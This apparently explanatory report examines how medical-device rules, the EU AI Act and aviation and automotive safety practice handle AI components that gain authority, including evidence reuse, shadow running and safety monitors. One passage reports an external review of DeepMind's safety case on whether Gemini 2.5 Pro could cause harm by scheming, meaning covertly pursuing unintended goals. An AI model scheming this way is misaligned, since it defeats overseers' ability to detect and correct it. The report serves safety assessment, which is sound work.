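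Tesla expanded the role of its robotaxi software in Austin, Texas, by removing the safety monitor from some cars. When the service opened in June 2025, a Tesla employee rode in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that some rides no longer had a monitor on board. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said the company would start with a few such cars among the supervised ones and increase the proportion. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires state authorisation for commercial driverless services, but companies then still had several months to obtain it.

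By then Tesla had reported several Austin crashes to NHTSA, but the descriptions were withheld from the public as confidential. An outsider would have needed to know how often the monitors had intervened, and what would have happened if they had not, to judge whether they could safely leave. Neither Tesla nor Waymo published an ASIL with its announcement, so the public could not tell whether either company had re-rated any part of its system.

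## How do medical-device rules and the EU AI Act treat a change of purpose?

Under both medical-device rules and the EU AI Act, a maker's duties depend largely on the product's declared intended purpose, which US law calls the intended use. A new purpose usually requires a fresh assessment, even if the software stays the same. Both sets of rules deal less well with a product that gains authority while its declared purpose stays the same.

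Suppose a company sells the X-ray-sorting model from the earlier example for use on chest X-rays. Its declared purpose is to put urgent images first in the reading order, and a radiologist still reads every image the same day. The company might later retrain the model, offer it for use on children, or let it diagnose patients without a radiologist. Hospitals might also come to depend on it more than the company intended.

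### How medical software gets its class

Under IEC 62304, medical software can be class A if the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. Otherwise, it is class B if its failure could cause a non-serious injury despite those safeguards, and class C if the injury could be serious or fatal. Manufacturers determine the class from the risk analysis that ISO 14971 requires for the whole device.

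The X-ray model could wrongly mark a collapsed lung as routine. If a radiologist reads every image the same day, the manufacturer might judge that the delay could cause only a non-serious injury, which puts the model in class B. If a clinic uses the model alone to decide whom to send home, the same error could be fatal, which puts the model in class C.

Moving from B to C requires the manufacturer to write and check a detailed design for each software unit. As in aviation, these documents describe the code around a trained model but little of what the model has learned. The manufacturer would still need separate evidence that the model can diagnose.

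IEC 62304 also requires the manufacturer to analyse every software change for new causes of hazardous situations and for effects on existing safeguards. That analysis would cover a new diagnostic output, but not a clinic's decision to do without a radiologist, because that decision does not change the software. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to collect information after sale, which could reveal the clinic's decision if someone reports it.

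### When the FDA requires a new submission

In the United States, most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a 510(k), a notification in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) helps manufacturers and agency staff decide when a software change needs another notification.

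Healthcare Dive quoted Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, as saying that a new submission is necessary if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. A technical change can therefore require a submission even if the device's purpose stays the same, as can a major change in purpose without any change to the software.

RAPS's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on 510(k) Device Modifications* describes the more detailed questions in the 2016 draft. A manufacturer would probably need a new submission if a software change could cause or alter a hazardous situation, require a new risk control, or affect how the device works clinically. A change that only strengthened cybersecurity or restored the device to its cleared specification would usually not need one. Manufacturers answer these questions themselves, just as railway and reactor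 operators screen their own changes.

Under this screen, a company could probably speed up image loading without a new submission, but would probably need one to retrain the X-ray model to find more collapsed lungs, because that affects the model's clinical performance. A company that wanted to retrain every few months could therefore need a new submission each time, and might leave a known weakness uncorrected to avoid the cost.

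### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA addresses this problem with the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) notes that such plans may be particularly useful for AI devices that their makers expect to evolve. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

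Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan describes the changes, sets out the manufacturer's protocol for developing, validating and introducing them, and assesses their impact. For the X-ray model, the description might allow yearly retraining on images of adults from three named types of scanner. The protocol would specify how the company collects the images, keeps test data separate from training data, and decides whether to release the retrained model. It might require each new version to find at least 95 per cent of collapsed lungs and to do no worse than the authorised version in any listed group of patients. The impact assessment would weigh the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of the changes combined.

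Every change under the plan must keep the device within its intended use. The table applies this limit to the X-ray model; the answers are illustrative.

| Proposed change | Could a plan cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly retraining on adult images from the same scanners | Yes | The purpose stays the same, and the company can set the tests in advance |
| Support for a fourth type of scanner | Probably | The company can specify the tests that images from the new scanner must pass |
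| Use on children | Probably not | Children's X-rays differ, and so may the balance of benefit and risk |
| Diagnosing a collapsed lung for a radiologist to confirm | No | The model would now diagnose as well as set the reading order |
| Diagnosing without a radiologist | No | The purpose is new, and the human check has gone |

A model that works very well for triage can still be poor at diagnosis. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, and the model marks 200 patients' images as urgent, including those of 19 of the 20. That may be good enough for setting the reading order, since a false alarm only moves an image up the queue. But if every urgent mark counted as a diagnosis, 181 of the 200 would be wrong. The FDA would therefore need evidence about the new task, which a long record of successful triage would not supply.

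Under a plan, the FDA examines the limits and the test methods before anyone trains the later versions, so the plan's protection depends on how well those tests represent future patients. The limits also need a fixed point of comparison. If each version could be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 95 to 90 per cent. Comparing every version with the one the FDA authorised would prevent this.

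### What a British workshop found

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, supports change control plans, but British regulations do not yet formally provide for them. On 11 February 2026 it discussed how they might work at a workshop within AI Airlock, its programme for testing how to regulate medical AI, with participants from the National Health Service (NHS), NICE (which advises on NHS treatments), industry, universities and other organisations. Participants first tried out a draft flowchart for deciding whether a change is significant, based on the product's purpose, then the technical change, then its impact. They then applied their ideas to three products.

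MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports the participants' views, not the regulator's policy. The workshop was a structured discussion, so nobody updated a device under a change control plan and measured what happened to patients. The report is better evidence of where experts find the rules hard to apply than of whether such plans are safe.

The participants agreed that a plan should not cover changes that alter the intended purpose or raise the risk class. They found it harder to tell when a purpose has changed, particularly if the manufacturer has declared it broadly. A product declared for "all patients" might never appear to leave that purpose, even if its training data included few children. Most participants thought that extending a product from adults to children, or from professionals to the public, would probably be significant. They also thought a change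 was more likely to be significant if it reduced human oversight or increased automation, but it remained unclear how to classify such changes.

The first product was DeepX AI's Dermosight, which helps clinicians assess possible skin cancers photographed in pharmacies. The participants were concerned that British datasets contain few images of darker skin and that an overall accuracy figure can hide the resulting errors. Suppose nine in ten cancers in the test data are on lighter skin. An update raises the share of these cancers that the tool finds from 90 to 92 per cent, but lowers the share it finds on darker skin from 85 to 75 per cent. Overall sensitivity rises from 89.5 to 90.3 per cent, so the update would pass a test based only on the overall figure.

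The participants supported plans that allow retraining to close such gaps, within limits agreed beforehand. But the company may not find enough suitable images in Britain, and regulators have not settled whether it could use foreign or synthetic ones. Synthetic images can also amplify bias in the data used to generate them.

The second product, NHS Safe Summarisation, uses a large language model to summarise patients' records for clinicians. Its developers can change the underlying model, its instructions, the documents supplied to it or the surrounding workflow. The participants thought a plan could cover small changes to the instructions, but that switching to another version of the model would usually fall outside it. Testing is also harder because the same record can produce different summaries. A useful test would therefore measure how often the tool invents facts, leaves out important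 ones or gives them the wrong emphasis. A second AI system could help to grade the summaries, but it might miss the same kinds of errors that the first one makes.

Eye2Gene, the third product, is still a research tool. It analyses scans of the retina together with genetic data to help identify inherited eye diseases. Its developers expect to add genes over time, and the participants discussed whether a new gene would be a planned change or a new intended use. They agreed that adding a gene would require reassessment if the approved plan had not specified it, or if the evidence gathered before sale did not support it. The diseases are so rare that large trials may be impossible. A fixed set of test cases would become less representative as the tool covered more genes, but replacing the set would remove the fixed point of comparison.

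The participants largely agreed that plans should track successive updates against specific performance measures and specify when their cumulative effect requires reassessment. They also thought a plan should exclude any change the manufacturer cannot monitor properly, and should specify when to return to an earlier version. Removing the AI entirely may be impractical once a hospital has reorganised its staff around it.

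### When the EU AI Act treats a change as a new system

The AI Act became law in 2024 and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk if its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The "provider", usually the developer, must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The "deployer", an organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties.

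CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a later change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose. The modified system then legally counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment, although the European Commission's general product guidance does not require repeating tests on aspects the change did not affect.

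Under the act, if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that its provider determined at the initial assessment and recorded in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. This exemption resembles the FDA's plan, but that plan lists particular updates for the regulator to authorise, while the EU exemption is part of the definition of a substantial modification. The changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so a provider cannot use the exemption to let a system learn a new purpose.

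Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version. The same happens if it gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the company takes on a provider's duties even though it has not changed the chat system's model.

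This rule assigns responsibility to the party that chose the new role, which is reasonable because the original provider may not know about it. But that party may lack the information it needs for the assessment, so the original provider must cooperate unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE notes that the act does not appear to require the new provider to tell the original one about the change. An original provider that serves thousands of customers over the internet may have no practical way to find out.

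### Where the tests are unclear

CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes this report. Those companies would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification, so CERRE's recommendation to exclude routine updates from it calls for caution. The report's examples are still useful because readers can check them against the law.

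In the first example, a retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for junior shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose employees for promotion, gives it their attendance records, and adds analysis of video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. The classification is less certain if the retailer only extends the system to every advertised job, retrains it on recent applications, or lowers the score needed for the shortlist. Lowering the score uses a setting that the vendor supplied and doesn't alter the code or the training data, but it can still change who gets an interview.

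The answer may depend on how the first provider scoped the initial assessment. CERRE points out that providers can define this scope broadly or narrowly. A broad scope costs more at first but makes later changes less likely to count as unforeseen. If assessors do not insist on evidence for the whole scope, a provider could use broad wording to reduce later scrutiny.

The rules are harder still to apply to connected systems. In CERRE's hospital example, one system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The first provider retrains its model under a plan it declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But suppose the update moves 80 of every 1,000 patients from the high-risk group to the low-risk one. Stronger signs of trouble are now needed before the ward system alerts staff about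 those 80. The ward system's behaviour has changed even though its provider did nothing, and neither system's change record would show the combined effect.

A purpose can also change gradually. A company might give all its staff a general AI assistant, which its recruiters might first use to summarise CVs and later to compare candidates. CERRE finds it unclear when this would make the company the provider of a high-risk system. The uncertainty is greater for agents, AI systems that plan and act with some independence, because an agent could enter a high-risk area while working on a broader task that nobody had described as high-risk.

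Commission guidelines may settle some of these cases. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, the draft guidelines on classification cover connected systems and agents that coordinate their actions, if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidance on substantial modification. CERRE suggests listing changes that do and do not qualify, and counting changes to human oversight among those that may affect compliance.

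### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties before they took effect. The postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a purpose on the high-risk list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives medical devices, toys and lifts as examples of these products. It advises companies not to expect another delay, because the Omnibus sets fixed dates that do not depend on when technical standards are ready.

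High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date will come under the act only if their design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This transitional rule does not mention purpose, so a company that extended an older high-risk system to new users without redesigning it could argue that the system was still exempt.

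The Omnibus also strengthened the duty to help a new provider. The original provider must now share enough technical documentation for the assessment, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing where relevant. It can be fined if it does not. A provider that has ruled out high-risk use remains exempt from this duty.

The part of the AI Act that applies directly to products no longer covers machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Aviation already has a similar arrangement, which is why EASA is writing its own rules for AI.

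The European Trade Union Confederation opposes the move, arguing in Social Europe that machinery will have no equivalent AI-specific safeguards until the Commission acts. It gives the example of a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. The new rules could be weaker, since nobody has yet seen the final text. The two-year wait is a less convincing objection, because the act's requirements for medical devices and other regulated products will not apply until August 2028 either. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, also has its own concept of substantial modification, which CERRE describes as similar.

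The unions also fear a narrower definition of "safety component", the term that determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Under the new text, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or automation does not qualify. The forklift's braking system would still be a safety component because its purpose is to prevent collisions.

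The definition of a safety component also covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if its maker describes it as a convenience. Suppose software that shortens waiting times in a lift begins to control how quickly the doors close, and the lift's owner removes the sensor that stops them. The software's declared purpose could still be efficiency, but its failure could now injure someone. Like a hazard assessment, this part of the definition considers the consequences of failure, so regulators don't have to rely on the declared purpose, though someone still has to notice that those consequences have changed.

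### More authority for the same purpose

The X-ray model can gain authority in this way without any change to its software or declared purpose. Suppose a hospital takes 500 chest X-rays a day, and the model marks 100 as urgent. Radiologists used to read all 500 the same day, but after staff cuts they can read only 450. They read the urgent images first, so the routine queue grows by 50 a day and reaches 1,500 after 30 days. They read 350 routine images a day, so a new one then waits more than four days. If the model wrongly marks a collapsed lung as routine, that image now waits more than four days instead of a few hours.

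The model still only sets the reading order, and a radiologist still reads every image. Under IEC 62304, the longer delay might move the software from class B to class C, because the safeguard outside the software has become weaker. But the FDA's tests for a new submission start from a change to the device, and the manufacturer has made none. The AI Act requires human oversight, so weaker oversight could affect compliance. However, a substantial modification must be a change to the AI system, and a cut in hospital staff probably does not qualify.

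An authorised update can also increase a model's influence on diagnosis. A new version might replace "possible collapsed lung" with "collapsed lung, 97 per cent". Its accuracy could stay within the limits of the plan, but radiologists might question it less often. The Airlock participants noted that small adjustments to how a tool presents its output, or fits into a clinician's work, could gradually reduce independent judgement.

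They had the same worry about NHS Safe Summarisation, because clinicians may review its summaries less thoroughly as they grow used to them. The MHRA's report suggests watching for shorter review times and less feedback, but both signs are ambiguous. A clinician who takes 20 seconds instead of 60 may have become careless, or may have learned where the important facts appear. The participants thought manufacturers should design tools that support real review, and suggested treating a decline in oversight quality as a change that needs managing.

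A more precise declaration of purpose would help under both regimes. The company could declare that its model sets the reading order only where a radiologist reads every image within 24 hours. The hospital with the four-day queue would then be outside the stated conditions of use, and the company would know what to monitor. The workshop concluded that a declaration works as a boundary only if the manufacturer writes it in enough detail. But a narrow declaration makes a product harder to sell and later changes more likely to need review, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to keep it broad.

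## How much of the old evidence still counts in the new role?

When a hazard assessment raises a component's level, the developers need evidence that the old level didn't require, and they may never have produced it. With ordinary software, they can often produce this evidence later by working back from the code, as DO-178C allows. A trained network has no written rules to work back from, so its developers have to check whether their data records are good enough, whether their tests were independent, and whether both cover the new operational design domain.

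### What developers can rebuild

Suppose the company that sells the X-ray-sorting model wants it to diagnose collapsed lungs without a radiologist. If the company kept no records of which images it used, who labelled them or which ones it discarded, nobody can recover that information from the trained model. The old labels may also be unsuitable for the new role, because "urgent" and "routine" are not diagnoses. The company could relabel the images and train a new model, but the old model's years of use would be much weaker evidence about the new one.

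A missing test set is easier to replace. Hodge and colleagues describe two safeguards, keeping the test data out of training and having independent testers check the finished model. A test set also loses its independence if developers use the results to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of the X-ray model each find 95 per cent of collapsed lungs, and the company tests them all on the same 400 cases. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 97 per cent by luck. The company can correct this by testing the chosen version on fresh cases, even years after training.

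To check coverage, engineers need to compare the new role's conditions with those in the old data. Christensen and colleagues propose a way to describe the operating domain from recorded data. A new condition counts as inside the domain if it lies close enough to the recorded ones. The method also counts how often each condition occurred. Engineers could use it to find parts of the new role that have no nearby data. It works only for recorded quantities, so if the X-ray files leave out patients' ages, a move from adults to children might not show up. A recorded condition also counts as inside the domain even if the component handled it badly.

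### From a safety target to an error rate

Developers also need to know how accurate the component must be in its new role. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives the required accuracy for a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The pilots watch for these signs themselves, so a missed warning is a minor failure. Under the safety analysis, the learned component may miss a sign in at most two of every 10,000 taxi operations. Its network examines 12 images of each sign, and the component confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. Treating the images as independent, Pai calculates that the network can miss the sign in up to about 12 per cent of images and stay within that limit, and sets the requirement at 10 per cent to leave a margin. Testing to that margin takes about 26,400 independent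 images.

The system can also brake the aircraft automatically, which Pai leaves out of the analysis. Suppose pilots came to rely on the braking, so that a missed sign became a major failure. Aviation's limit for major failures is 100 times lower than for minor ones, so the component could miss only two signs in a million operations. By Pai's formula, the permitted miss rate per image would fall only from about 12 to about 6 per cent, which sounds achievable.

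But consecutive images of the same sign are not independent. If glare hides the sign in all 12 images once in 10,000 operations, the component can still meet the old target, but it misses the new one by a factor of 50. Pai warns that developers can assume independence when they set the requirement but not when they verify it. For the new role, they would have to test on whole sequences of images, and the old single-image tests would help little.

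### What failure-free hours can prove

A component that has worked for years also has a service history. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λ*n*). This chance falls to 5 per cent when λ ≈ 3/*n*, so engineers who have seen no failures in *n* hours can use 3/*n* as a 95 per cent upper bound on λ, the same bound they use for test cases.

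Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 30 million failure-free hours. A single machine would need more than 3,400 years to accumulate them, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need ten years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n* and the requirement to about 47 million hours.

After a failure, developers may want to retrain the model and start a new record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites an older result that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing. Even this may overestimate the retrained model's reliability, because retraining can introduce errors in cases the old version handled correctly.

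Two papers from 1993 showed how far such evidence falls short of the strictest targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if an observer knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. An engineer who expects a million failure-free hours after such a test must already have believed the program was that reliable.

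Such a belief can come from careful design and from experience with similar systems. Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s Littlewood began asking how Airbus had got from a 10⁻⁹ requirement to a claim that it had been met, but also notes that scheduled air transport is remarkably safe. Development assurance may therefore achieve more than statistics can demonstrate. But developers of learned components have less reason to start with a strong belief, because they have far fewer similar projects to draw on than makers of conventional flight software, who have decades of them.

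The 3/*n* rule also depends on several assumptions. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) set these out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* for engineers who hope to "just put in the numbers". The chance of failure must stay constant, and one outcome must not affect the next. Someone must have noticed every failure, including those that another fault concealed. The future mix of inputs must match the past mix.

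A frozen network can meet some of these conditions more easily than most software, because the output of many networks depends only on the current input. The condition on inputs is much harder to meet. Ladkin and Littlewood insist on taking "identical" literally. Their example is software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurred in the service history but occasionally occurs in the new use, the software will stop doing its job each time, despite its clean record.

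### When the conditions change

Suppose a component fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour in easy conditions and 10⁻⁴ in hard ones. If 1 per cent of its hours are hard, its overall rate is 0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. If its operators raise the share of hard hours to 20 per cent, the rate becomes 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.2 × 10⁻⁴, or about 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. The component itself hasn't changed, but it now fails about eighteen times as often because it spends more of its time in hard conditions.

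Its service history could easily have hidden this. Under the old mix of conditions, it had a 58 per cent chance of running for 500,000 hours without a failure. The 3/*n* rule would then give an upper bound of 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but the true rate in the new role is more than three times that. The bound was valid only for the old mix.

Engineers can make a better estimate if the log records the conditions. Only 5,000 of the 500,000 hours were hard, so the record supports a bound of 3/5,000, or 6 × 10⁻⁴, for hard conditions. Hard conditions make up 20 per cent of the new role, so they alone could contribute 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to the overall rate. The old record therefore supports a bound for the new role that is 20 times weaker than the original one.

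In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could take a program's reliability in one environment and predict it in another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, offer a partial solution. They object that current practice often either counts old evidence in full or discards it. In their example, a self-driving car has operated in a city in winter, and engineers must now judge it for summer. The engineers are 90 per cent sure that the car is no more likely to fail in summer, because there are fewer difficult situations. They want to show that it fails in at most one scenario in 1,000. Starting from cautious assumptions, they can be 84 per cent confident of this after 200 failure-free summer scenarios, and 90 per cent confident if they also count 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios.

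Those 1,000 winter scenarios provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. This is a favourable case, because the car is the same and the new conditions are probably easier. Scope expansion often takes a component into harder conditions. The old record should then count for even less, because engineers have no good reason to believe that the component is at least as safe there.

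The log must also distinguish between kinds of error. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study software that decides whether a car's safety system should intervene. If the log records only that the software failed, an assessor can't tell false alarms from missed hazards. They find that an assessor who tries to allow for this cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The missing detail can matter more in a new role, because a false alarm that would only annoy a driver as a warning could cause a rear-end collision if the car brakes by itself.

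### Advisory hours and shadow running

Hours in an advisory role reflect the person's corrections as well as the model's performance, as the cruise-altitude adviser's service history would. Suppose a model advises people for 300,000 hours without harm. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁵ per hour, but this applies to the model and the person together. If the person misses only one error in 100, the model could be making an error every 1,000 hours and still have this record. Under Ladkin and Littlewood's condition about concealed failures, these hours can count as evidence about the model alone only if someone also logged and checked its suggestions.

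Shadow running can provide some of the missing evidence. Operators run the model under the new role's conditions and log its outputs without acting on them. The inputs come from real use, the model's errors harm nobody, and engineers can find mistakes that a person would have corrected.

Shadow testing works best if the model's output would not change its later inputs. The X-ray model could diagnose every patient without its diagnoses being used, and the company could compare them with later scans. Werling and colleagues describe a similar method that BMW uses during development. Engineers record sensor data during test-track experiments, then run new versions of the software on the recordings instead of repeating the experiments.

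Shadow running is less informative for a component that controls something. Suppose the cruise-altitude adviser, running in shadow, would have climbed, but the pilot stayed level. All its later inputs come from the pilot's altitude, so the log doesn't show what the adviser would have done after climbing. Errors that build on one another could remain hidden.

Judging the outputs can be difficult too. Salako and Muhammad explain that if a safety monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the braking may or may not have been necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, including how other drivers would have reacted, and the answer depends on their simulation. In shadow running, the same problem arises whenever the human driver acts. Reviewers could examine only the cases where the model and the driver disagreed, but they would miss the errors that both made.

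Shadow hours also give no evidence about how well people will supervise the model once it is in charge. The 3/*n* rule still applies, so a trial of 30,000 hours without an error supports a claim of no better than 10⁻⁴ errors per hour. After the trial, a gradual release can add evidence while limiting harm. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Bishop and colleagues that links each stage of deployment to a cautious prediction for a limited period ahead, based on safe operation so far.

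### Keeping the component at its old level

If developers can't produce the evidence for a higher level, they can change the system around the component so that its failures do less harm. For a learned component in aviation, this may be the only option if the new role would otherwise require a level stricter than C.

| Approach | What the added part does | Independence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit | Keeps every command within a safe range | The component cannot change or bypass the limit |
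| Independent monitor | Blocks commands that break a safety rule | The monitor does not share the component's faulty data or its blind spots |
| Simple backup | Takes over or stops the machine | Whatever disables the component leaves the backup's sensors, power and controls working |
| Split requirement | Performs the same safety task in parallel | No single cause can defeat both parts, and each can meet the requirement alone |

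With the first three approaches, the added part must meet the higher level. If the requirement is split between parts, each part may have a lower level than one part would need alone.

An output limit needs the least independence because it doesn't have to interpret the situation. The steering limiter in a lane-keeping aid, for example, works without a camera. But an output limit helps only if every command within it is safe, which the original limit on each MCAS movement did not ensure. Werling and colleagues used a limit on behaviour in a simulation of a car in a traffic jam. The risk of hitting a vehicle that partly blocked the lane was too high, so they reduced it by limiting how much faster the car could travel than the traffic in the next lane, without changing the sensors.

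In theory, an independent monitor can reduce risk much further. Like a human checker, though, it has to catch the errors that the component actually makes. Littlewood and Strigini explain that it may do worse on these because some inputs are hard for every version of a program, even if separate teams wrote the versions.

Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If they fail independently, they both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. Now suppose all the misses occur in the hardest 1 per cent of encounters, where each detector misses one pedestrian in ten. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at the strictest levels. Measuring how often both parts fail together would take about as much testing as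 the whole system would.

Some monitors detect unfamiliar inputs instead of bad outputs. They are useful when a component's role expands, because they can hand control to a person or a backup when conditions differ from those in the training data. They can still miss errors on inputs that resemble the training data, because the model may not have learned to handle all of those inputs correctly.

A monitor that is itself a learned model needs its own safety evidence and operational design domain. Christensen and colleagues therefore exclude neural networks from their method and use a fixed mathematical test. Engineers must decide in advance what share of valid conditions the test may wrongly reject. If this share is too low, the test will accept more unsuitable conditions, but a share that is too high may tempt operators to turn the test off.

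Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine a self-parking car's operating limits by learning rules from simulations. One rule in their example excludes speeds above about 44 km/h in certain light and fog. Another permits speeds above about 57 km/h in the same conditions if there is little rain. These rules contradict each other, so an engineer would have to review them before using them to justify wider operating limits.

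A simple backup can avoid some of these problems. In BMW's design, one channel handles ordinary, comfortable driving, and a separate, simpler mechanism brakes if that channel doesn't react strongly enough to a hazard, so safety doesn't depend on the more complicated channel. A simple backup is also easier to prove correct. If the main component fails on one demand in 10,000 and engineers are 99 per cent sure that the backup contains no fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million, even if the same inputs are difficult for both. This calculation covers design faults, but not broken sensors or lost power. The backup also needs a safe action to take, such as stopping, which works for a warehouse robot but not for an aircraft in flight.

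Splitting a requirement is the hardest option to justify for learned components. ISO 26262 lets two ASIL B parts together meet an ASIL D requirement if they are sufficiently independent and each meets the original requirement alone. No camera, radar or lidar channel detects every obstacle, so Werling and colleagues conclude that none meets the second condition. In their example, each channel must keep the full level of the requirement, even though the car brakes if any two of the three detect a hazard. They suggest revising the standard to allow a numerical argument, but the industry would first have to agree on the assumptions behind it. The argument would also have to include shared causes of failure. Rain, for example, shortens the sensors' detection range and lengthens the car's stopping distance, so engineers who treat the two effects as unrelated will underestimate the risk of a collision.

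## What happens when an AI component never had a level?

A general-purpose AI model has no criticality level when its developer releases it, because nobody has yet decided what job it will do. A hazard assessment starts from a function, but customers may use the same language model to write emails or plan repairs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such models working as assistants in flight operations, medicine, education and scientific research. Many of them are agents that can use software tools.

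Suppose a water company uses a general-purpose agent to summarise a treatment plant's logs, and a year later lets it set the chlorine dose. The agent now has more authority, but the company has no earlier hazard assessment of it to reopen. Even if the plant's change procedure flags the new connection, the engineers must give a first rating to a component that another company built for general use.

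### A safety case without a level

Developers can leave the same gap when they assess their own models. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that DeepMind had not classified the system on any recognised criticality scale or set a numerical target for reducing risk. They concluded that nobody could determine how good the evidence had to be.

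For example, if a developer runs 300 independent, representative tests without a failure, the 3/*n* rule supports a failure rate of no more than about one in 100. That may be enough for a tool whose errors waste a few minutes, but it is far too weak for one whose errors could kill someone. A reviewer therefore needs to know the component's criticality level to judge whether the test results are good enough.

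The reviewers estimated criticality themselves from the three factors that carmakers use. They put severity in the highest class. Exposure depended on what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment", which could cover DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. Controllability was doubtful because scheming is covert by definition. Together, these factors pointed to high criticality. The exercise suggests that engineers can apply an existing scale to a general-purpose model once someone has described where it will be used.

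DeepMind may have an analysis that it did not publish. The reviewers also could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had meant it as research, which would not need a level.

### Grading a robot by the evidence behind it

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for AI that acts through a physical body, such as a robot arm. A level applies to one combination of system, task, body, operating conditions, authority and evidence, so the same robot can have different levels for different jobs.

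| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim, however impressive the demonstration |
| T1 | Narrow, predefined behaviour within independent physical limits, under constant supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and a person who can take over in time |
| T3 | A complete task in validated conditions; the robot detects when it must stop or ask for help |
| T4 | Several tasks, including foreseeable failures that the robot handles without prompt human help |
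| T5 | A claim that stays justified while tasks, models and conditions change under a controlled process |

Assessors consider capability, safety, the engineering of the whole system, the evidence, and how people govern the robot in use. The level cannot exceed what the weakest safety-critical dimension supports, so a very capable robot with poor monitoring might stay at T1.

The proposal lists changes that can invalidate a level:

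- retraining, replacing or adapting the model
- updating controllers, firmware or other software
- replacing or recalibrating sensors
- changing tools, payloads, mechanical parts or the workspace
- changing networks, cloud services or cybersecurity
- adding tasks, users or ways of interacting, or changing the rules on authority
- incidents, newly discovered hazards and wider operating conditions

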